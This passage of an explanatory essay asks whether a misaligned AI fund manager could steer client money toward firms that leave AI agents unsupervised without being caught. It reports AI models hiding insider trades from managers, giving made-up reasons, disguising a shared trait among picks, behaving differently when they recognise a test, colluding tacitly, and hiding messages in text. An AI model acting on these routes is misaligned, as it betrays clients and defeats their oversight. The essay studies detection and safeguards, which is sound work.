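Finance researchers have long faced a similar problem in telling skilled fund managers from lucky ones. They try to measure a fund's alpha, the return it earns beyond that of a comparable mix of passive investments. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied US equity funds from 1984 to 2006. They simulated the funds' histories 10,000 times, keeping the real variation in returns but setting every fund's true alpha to zero. The actual results before expenses had more extreme winners and losers than the simulations, so luck could not explain all of them. The spread was consistent with true alpha varying across funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percent a year.

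Fama and French could make that estimate for the funds as a group because they had data on over 1,300 funds in an average month, but a client assessing one AI manager has only one fund's record. They also found that active funds together trailed their benchmarks by roughly 1 percent a year after expenses. An AI that charged almost no fee could therefore lose about 1 percent a year to steering and still have returns like those of an ordinary active fund.

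In *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) tested a popular method for sorting funds into good, bad and average, using simulated funds whose true alphas they knew. The method classified 90 percent of funds with a true alpha of 1 percent a year, and 65 percent of those with 2 percent, as having none. Even 200 years of data might not be enough for accurate estimates. The real funds had about 150 monthly returns on average, or twelve and a half years. Over that time, a shortfall of 1 percent a year with a tracking error of 5 percent gives a t-statistic of only about 0.7.

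Researchers still disagree about how many managers have skill. Harvey and Liu (2022) showed in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* that Fama and French's method can miss skill even when some funds have large alphas. They also showed that an earlier method, by Robert Kosowski and colleagues, too often finds skill when there is none.

A client could buy an index fund instead of trying to pick good managers. Fama and French expect a portfolio of cheap index funds to do about as well as the top 3 percent of active funds, according to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*. An AI that ran the index fund could steer firms only through shareholder votes.

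### What steering costs the fund

Steering may cost much less than 1 percent a year. Cochrane and Moskowitz explain in *Luck versus Skill* that if share prices already reflect public information, managers cannot earn unusual returns by trading on it. By the same reasoning, a manager who picks shares for reasons unrelated to returns should expect to lose only trading costs. If the AI favours companies that let AI agents act without human approval, and their shares are fairly priced, the clients bear some extra risk but give up almost no expected return. The shortfall would then be too small to detect, however long the fund's record.

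The AI loses money when its own buying raises the price. If the fund spends $2 billion on 2 percent of a firm and pushes the share price from $100 to $102, it pays about $101 per share on average, overpaying by $20 million, or 0.02 percent of its assets. Doing this in 50 such firms would use all its money and cost it $1 billion, or 1 percent of its assets. With a price multiplier of 2.5 instead of 1, the cost would be 2.5 percent.

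The fund pays this premium once, when it buys. Its results would look better at first, because it would hold shares priced at $102 that had cost $101. The loss would appear only when the price fell back. If the whole 1 percent loss appeared in the first year and the tracking error was 2 percent, the t-statistic would be 0.5 after one year and 0.25 after four, because random variation in returns would keep accumulating while the loss stayed at 1 percent.

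If the fund replaced all its holdings every three years, the premium would be about a third of a percent a year, before the cost of selling. With a tracking error of 2 percent, the premium would take 144 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Even then, it would not be evidence of steering, because an honest manager who moved that much money would also push up prices.

More forceful steering costs more. Overpaying by $6 million on each of the 330 start-up deals would cost 2 percent of the fund a year, which clients might take 4 to 25 years to notice, depending on the tracking error. If the AI spent $10 billion a year on stakes worth half that, the fund would lose 5 percent a year. Clients would then have good evidence of a problem within about four years, even at the higher tracking error, provided someone valued the stakes honestly. Returns are therefore a reasonable check on an AI that sacrifices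 a lot of its clients' money, but a poor check on one that buys ordinary shares for its own reasons.

### What holdings, votes and risk reports add

Clients can usually see more than a fund's returns. *Evaluating Mutual Fund Performance* (Kothari and Warner, 2001) used simulated funds to show that standard measures of returns have little ability to detect even an alpha of 3 percent a year. Analysing the individual shares a fund bought and sold was much more effective. A client could use this approach to check whether an AI's purchases of favoured companies did worse than its other purchases.

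A fund's holdings can also reveal a pattern that doesn't lower returns. Suppose an AI picks stocks for a fund, and 30 percent of the companies it can choose from let AI agents act without human approval. If it chose 90 companies without regard to that policy, the fund would hold about 27 that have it, with a standard deviation of about 4. If the fund held 45, the excess would be more than four standard deviations, and the client could see it on the first day.

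The client would have to know which trait to look for, though, and the list of holdings would show the tilt but not the reason for it. The reason might be innocent, such as a preference for software companies, which may use unsupervised agents more than other firms do.

Steering through votes would not show up in a fund's returns, but US mutual funds have to publish their votes. A client might notice that an AI repeatedly opposed directors who wanted human checks on AI agents. However, the AI could usually justify its votes by pointing to some fault in each director.

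Risk reports show what a portfolio's holdings have in common, which explanations of single trades can leave out. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes an AI that strongly favoured pairs of shares whose prices moved closely together, but justified each company separately. The paper treats this as poor reasoning, but a misaligned AI could do the same on purpose to hide a trait the companies shared. A standard risk report would group the companies by industry or size, and would not show their policy on AI agents unless someone had included it.

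### Whether AI systems give their real reasons

The simplest check would be to ask the AI why it made a trade, but it may lie. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then one of the leading models, manage a simulated portfolio. It received an inside tip about a merger, which it was not supposed to use. GPT-4 sometimes traded on the tip and then hid this from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie.

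Some newer models do this too. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with seven models that anyone can download, none of them among the current leaders. An AI working alone used the tip in about a third of runs and misreported why it had traded in about nine-tenths of those. Teams of three agents used the tip about twice as often. Training the models on general examples of honesty that didn't involve insider trading greatly reduced the deception. The trades were simulated and another AI judged the reports, so the rates may not carry over to a real fund.

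A false report does not prove that an AI has an aim of its own. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that the researchers in the 2023 test supplied both the AI's role and the pressure to make money. He tested two newer models in a similar setting and found that they leaned more toward concealment when the manager did not already know about the tip, though the size of the effect depended heavily on how he phrased the question. He also found that a model asked to explain an earlier choice could make up a reason that had played no part in it.

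An AI can give a wrong reason without trying to hide anything. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found recurring mistakes in AI stock recommendations, including outdated information and faulty calculations, so a bad reason that a client caught would often be an ordinary error.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a client might hope to find the real motive there. An earlier experiment, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), gave models hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, acknowledged the hint only a quarter of the time. More recent results are mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted single steps from the written reasoning of 16 models. Most models' answers rarely changed, which suggests the deleted step had not mattered, but one model trained specifically to reason depended on nearly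 every step. The tasks included judging the tone of a text and solving maths problems, but not choosing investments.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It concludes that a model's explanation of one answer helps another AI predict how the model will answer similar questions. Such explanations would help a client predict what the AI would buy next. However, Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that leading developers have found the written reasoning of some of their newest models harder to monitor than that of earlier ones.

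Clients could require an AI to support each reason with evidence. *Loyal Agents* (2026) found that training made AI agents much better at citing facts that backed their stated reasons. This would help against careless mistakes, but an AI that wanted to buy a company for its own purposes could search for true facts in the company's favour and cite only those.

A client can also work out what drives an AI's decisions without asking it. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 investors who differed in age, income, risk tolerance and other traits, and asked four OpenAI models to recommend a portfolio for each. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to see which facts best predicted the advice. For most of the OpenAI models, the investor's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable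 of the four, drew on a wider range of facts.

The same method could test for steering. A client could show the AI a thousand invented companies, some of which required humans to approve AI agents' actions, and check whether this requirement affected its choices when profits, debts and prices were the same. The test would take days rather than decades and would not depend on the AI being honest about its reasons. But the client would have to guess which trait to test, and an AI that recognised the test could choose differently during it.

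## What changes if many funds rely on the same AI model?

A client who discovers that an AI manager has a hidden preference can move to another fund, but this achieves little if the new fund uses the same AI model. Few investment firms build their own large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most buy access from a handful of developers. One model could therefore influence the investment of far more money than any single fund holds.

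Suppose a thousand funds with $100 million each follow the recommendations of one model. Together they have as much money as the hypothetical $100 billion fund. If each puts an extra 2 percent of its assets into the $100 billion firm, it buys $2 million of shares, or 0.002 percent of the firm, far below the 5 percent stake that it would have to disclose. If the firm's return differs from the benchmark's by a standard deviation of 30 percent a year, the purchase alone gives each fund a tracking error of 0.6 percent. But the funds together buy 2 percent of the firm. With a price multiplier of 2.5, that would raise its share price by about 5 percent.

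The funds might also vote alike, as the largest index fund managers did when they pressed companies to appoint women directors. Funds that happened to use the same model would not have agreed to coordinate their votes, so US disclosure rules might not treat them as one group.

When many funds share a model, a bias in its picks is easier to detect in one respect. In the earlier example, a fund that picks 90 companies at random holds about 27 that leave AI agents unsupervised, so a single fund with 30 looks normal. But if a thousand funds hold 30 on average and otherwise choose independently, that average is more than twenty standard deviations above what random picks would produce. To detect this, someone would have to collect all the funds' holdings and know which model each fund used.

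Private investors who let AI agents trade for them are already in a similar position, with many accounts relying on a few models. Entrepreneur's *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* reports that the agents run on platforms such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

Investors that share a model could make similar choices because the model has an unintended bias, and there is a good deal of evidence for such shared biases. Separate AI traders might also learn to compete less aggressively with one another without communicating, though the evidence for this comes from simulations. Copies of a misaligned model might also knowingly pursue the same aim, but there is very little evidence on this kind of deliberate coordination.

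### Which investments language models favour

Language models tend to recommend famous companies. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models thousands of prompts describing an investor's circumstances, such as budget, time horizon and risk tolerance. Every model had Microsoft among the three stocks it gave the most money, and six had Apple in their top two. Qwen-Plus, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, put almost 32 percent of its stock money into Apple, which made up about 7 percent of the S&P 500 at the time. GPT-4o named Microsoft in roughly 83 percent of its stock recommendations. Telling the models to be fair or to think step by step made little difference on average.

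This bias would probably have little effect on Apple or Microsoft, which can pay for new projects out of their profits. It could matter more to the smaller companies that the models overlook. But the models agreed much less about which other stocks to recommend. The overlap between any two models was at most 0.39, where 1 means identical lists. The biases of different models may therefore partly cancel out for less famous companies, unless one model dominates the market.

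*Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 427 large US stocks. For each stock, a model received equal numbers of invented arguments for buying and selling, each predicting a 5 percent price change. It then had to choose ten times whether to buy or sell. The score was the difference between the number of buy and sell decisions, divided by ten. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest quarter. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.43 and 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance.

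Lee and colleagues describe the pattern as a preference for large companies. However, the score ignores whether the model bought or sold, so a model that sold a stock ten times out of ten would score as high as one that bought it every time. The scores show that some models make more consistent decisions about large companies, but not necessarily that they would buy more of those companies' stock.

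The models also often kept their decisions when given stronger evidence for the opposite choice. In another test, the arguments against a model's preferred investment style included a predicted price change of 15 percent, while those in favour still included one of 5 percent. Most of the models reversed their decision less than 60 percent of the time. Such a bias could persist despite news that ought to correct it. But Lee and colleagues point out that a model trained to reason might simply compare the two numbers, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

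Models also favour some countries. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini to advise investors aged 15, 30 or 50 who had $10,000 and different appetites for risk. The recommended portfolios had over 93 percent in US equities, compared with 59 percent in a global equity fund. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also recommended a higher percentage than the fund held. The prompt was in English and gave the amount in dollars, so the models may have treated the investor as American. Human investors often favour their own country too.

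A model can also favor foreign companies. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compared six-month share price predictions from ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, for nearly 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT's predictions were higher than DeepSeek's by 12.5 percent of the average share price, and less accurate. The two models' predictions did not differ significantly for US companies or for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names.

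Missing information was the likely cause. ChatGPT was most optimistic about companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese media, and too pessimistic about companies whose good news had appeared mainly there. When the prompt included summaries of Chinese news, the gap between the models disappeared. Funds that give the same model good data of their own might therefore share much less of its bias than private investors who simply ask a chatbot. But nobody can tell in advance which companies a model will favour without knowing what its training data left out.

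A preference for AI companies would be closer to what people fear from a misaligned AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with questions such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" AI appeared in about 41 percent of the investment lists. There is no correct figure to compare this with, so it may be too high or too low. The questions also asked for the best options at the moment, which makes models more likely to mention AI. The experiment counted sectors and themes, so it does not show that the models prefer particular AI companies.

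Another part of the study compared the models' salary estimates with real salaries. When Trabelsi and colleagues changed only a job's title to one related to AI, the estimates rose by about 10 percent. Real salaries for the AI jobs were less than 3 percent higher than for matched non-AI jobs. If models overrate AI companies' prospects to a similar degree, funds that follow them could make capital cheaper for the whole AI industry, which would be a case of drift.

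Someone with access to a model's internal workings might be able to change such a preference deliberately. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) investigates whether adjusting a single neuron, one of a model's small computing units, can move an investment preference toward a chosen target. If the method proved reliable, a developer could add or remove a bias across every fund that relied on the model.

### Why more funds do not average out a shared error

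Mistakes matter less in a large group when people make them independently, because one investor's excessive optimism offsets another's pessimism. A shared model removes part of this protection. Suppose each of *N* funds misjudges how much to put in a company, and these errors have a standard deviation of *s* and a correlation of ρ with one another. The average error then has a standard deviation of

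s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

A thousand funds with $100 billion in combined assets might each invest too much or too little in a company, with a typical error of 1 percent of the fund's assets. If the errors are independent, the typical combined error is about 0.03 percent of total assets, or $32 million. If the correlation between errors is 0.25, the combined error is 0.5 percent, or $500 million, and adding another thousand funds would hardly reduce it.

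Using models from different developers helps only if their errors differ. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated markets, two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. Each fund has a reason to use the best model it can get, even if a wider variety would make the market safer. Measuring how much capital each model manages could understate the problem, because several leading models might behave much like a single model.

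The same problem can arise inside one fund. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 AI agents build portfolios by different methods and another agent acts as chief investment officer. The paper warns that if all the agents run on one language model, 21 apparently different opinions could amount to "a single hidden bet." It recommends that funds use models from several developers alongside conventional software that applies a fixed formula.

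### How AI traders could learn not to compete

Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and each million shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each will buy about 3.3 million shares, the price will rise to about $106.70, and each will make $11.1 million. If each stops at 2.5 million, the price will reach only $105 and each will make $12.5 million. But this arrangement is hard to maintain, because a trader who secretly buys 3.75 million while the other holds back will make about $14 million.

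Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a more complicated version of this situation in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their AI traders used reinforcement learning, trying different trades and gradually favouring those that had earned more. The traders knew something about an asset's value that the rest of the market did not. They could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition.

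Dou and colleagues found two ways this can happen. In one, the traders learn to punish any trader that doesn't hold back. When the price moves further than it would if everyone held back, they all trade aggressively for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. This works when many other investors ignore new information and when there is little enough random trading that cheating shows in the price.

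In other conditions, the traders hold back because they learn badly. A trader that buys heavily and loses money through bad luck may stop making large purchases and never discover that such purchases are usually profitable. If every trader makes the same mistake, all of them earn more. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that this "artificial stupidity" can persist even when prices are efficient.

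In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to calling this collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection may matter a great deal to a court, but prices would reflect less of what the traders know whether or not it is called collusion.

Real funds might not learn to do this. The simulated traders faced the same market repeatedly, whereas real markets change and new competitors enter. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of earlier research, found that some results of this kind did not hold under random noise. It also suggested that collusion might be harder for algorithms that explore more.

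Learning speed is another limit. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms' pricing algorithms and found that they could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. In 36 percent of the simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments that made it unprofitable to undercut the other firm. A fund that trades once a day would need about 200 years to complete that many rounds. A program that trades every second would need less than 14 hours, but such traders rarely hold shares long enough to influence a company's managers much.

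Language models may not need this much practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on language models quickly reached high prices in a simulated product market without being told to collude.

If AI traders learned to trade less on what they know, this would not favour any particular company. It could still help a misaligned AI indirectly, because its rivals would be slower to correct the prices it distorts. The extra profits from trading this way would also give AI funds more capital.

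### Whether copies of a model would work together

Copies of a model can coordinate deliberately only if they share an aim and act on it. A copy that manages one of the thousand funds would have little reason to give up returns to buy 0.002 percent of a firm, because a stake that small achieves little alone. But it might expect the other copies to reason as it does and make the same purchase, in which case giving up returns could seem worthwhile. The copies could coordinate this way without exchanging any messages.

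Copies of the same model at different funds could carry out some plans much more easily than others. Each copy could follow a simple rule, such as favouring companies that leave AI agents unsupervised, without knowing what the others were doing. A campaign to replace a company's directors would be harder, because the copies would have to agree on the company, the candidates and the timing. They would also work under different mandates and instructions, and might not know how many other copies there were.

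Copies of the model that could send messages might try to hide them. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), by Sumeet Motwani and colleagues, tested whether language models could conceal information in ordinary-looking text. Most were poor at it, though GPT-4 was noticeably better than the others. In Onyame and colleagues' insider-trading experiment, teams of agents broke the rules more often than single agents, but the teams were working together on a task, and the experiment gave them no long-term aim.

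There is no public evidence that copies of a model in separate funds have coordinated to change what companies do. This is only mildly reassuring, because few funds let language models make decisions and nobody routinely compares the trades of funds that use the same model. A useful experiment would give each copy its own simulated fund, give all the copies a shared aim, prevent them from communicating, and measure whether they favoured the same companies more than their instructions could explain.

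A shared model would also give its developer unusual power to stop the coordination. If the developer discovered the aim, it could withdraw or retrain the model for all thousand funds at once. This would not work for funds that ran a downloaded copy on their own computers.

### Whether AI-driven funds already move together

The best data on real funds seem to contradict the worry about shared models. In the study of US hedge funds by Chen and colleagues, the average correlation between the returns of two AI-driven funds was just 0.021. For other funds, it was 0.124, according to NBER, which compared funds within the same strategy category.

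An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite. Its August 2025 abstract stated that AI funds "exhibit greater comovement than non-AI funds". By the May 2026 revision, the abstract reported lower comovement, without explaining the change. The two versions may have compared AI funds with different groups. Many AI funds follow macro strategies, so two of them may well move together more than two hedge funds picked at random, but less than two ordinary macro funds. This explanation is only a guess. The finding deserves some caution because it reversed between drafts.

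Even if the later result is right, it is weak evidence about funds that share a model. The data end in 2024, and the AI-driven funds in the study typically trained their own systems on data they had chosen. They had good reason to look for patterns their rivals had missed. By contrast, a thousand funds that asked the same language model the same question would all be relying on one system and its training data.

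Correlations between returns can also fail to reveal a shared lean toward one firm, which is what matters for influence. The extra 2 percent of its assets that each of the thousand funds put into one firm gives their returns a shared component with a standard deviation of 0.6 percent a year. If each fund's total return has a standard deviation of 10 percent, this raises the correlation between any two funds by 0.6² / 10², or about 0.004. That is too small to notice, even though the funds together own 2 percent of the firm. Comparing their holdings would be a much better test.

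### One risk system and many managers

Many investors already use the same software, BlackRock's Aladdin, to inform their decisions. Aladdin tracks what a portfolio holds and estimates how much it could lose, for example if interest rates rose. BlackRock uses it for its own funds and sells it to insurers, pension funds and other managers, including its rivals Vanguard and State Street. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that about a third of Aladdin's clients alone had $21.6 trillion on the platform.

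Aladdin estimates risks, but the managers decide what to buy, so Aladdin does not control the $21.6 trillion. Two managers can look at the same estimate and make opposite trades because they disagree about a company's prospects.

An error in Aladdin could still push many managers in the same direction. Suppose it estimated the yearly standard deviation of returns on a group of shares at 20 percent when the true figure was 30 percent. A manager who bought as much as a fixed risk limit allowed would buy 1.5 times the intended amount, as would every other manager who used the estimate this way. None would have broken a limit, because the error would be in the measurement.

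A language model that recommends companies comes closer to making the investment decision. Its influence depends on how often managers overrule it, which they may do less as they lose practice at judging companies themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models a market in which human skill declines as people rely on AI. Once investors' judgements in this market have become too alike, reducing AI use to the level at which that first happened is not enough to make them varied again, because the investors' own judgement has worsened in the meantime. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that dependence on one AI model would be easier to prevent than to undo.

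### What regulators have said about relying on a few providers

Regulators have noticed that financial firms depend on a few AI providers, though they worry mainly about market crashes and outages. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that widespread use of the same models or data could lead firms to take similar positions and react similarly when markets are under stress. A 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, found that the three most common outside suppliers of AI models accounted for 44 percent of the suppliers that firms named.

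The committee also considered a scenario closer to misalignment, in which an AI that trades for profit learns that it earns more in a crisis and then acts to make one more likely, without its managers intending this or knowing about it.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* in October 2025. It examined how financial firms depend on a few companies for chips, cloud computing and AI models. It also found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked consistent data.

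Crashes and steering need different remedies. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates AI wealth managers that all run the same risk checks. When prices fall, the managers sell, which lowers prices further and affects the next round of checks. Trading halts can interrupt a sudden fall like this, but they would do nothing about a thousand funds that each held slightly too much of the same companies for ten years.

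To detect a gradual bias in a model's investment advice, regulators would need to know which model each fund relies on and how much money follows that model's advice. US funds do not have to report this in their regular holdings disclosures. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for audits that measure how similarly AI models behave as a group, as well as tests of each model alone. Such an audit could ask all the leading models to assess the same invented companies, so it would not need any fund's confidential data. To work out how much capital was at stake, regulators would still need the funds to disclose which model they use.
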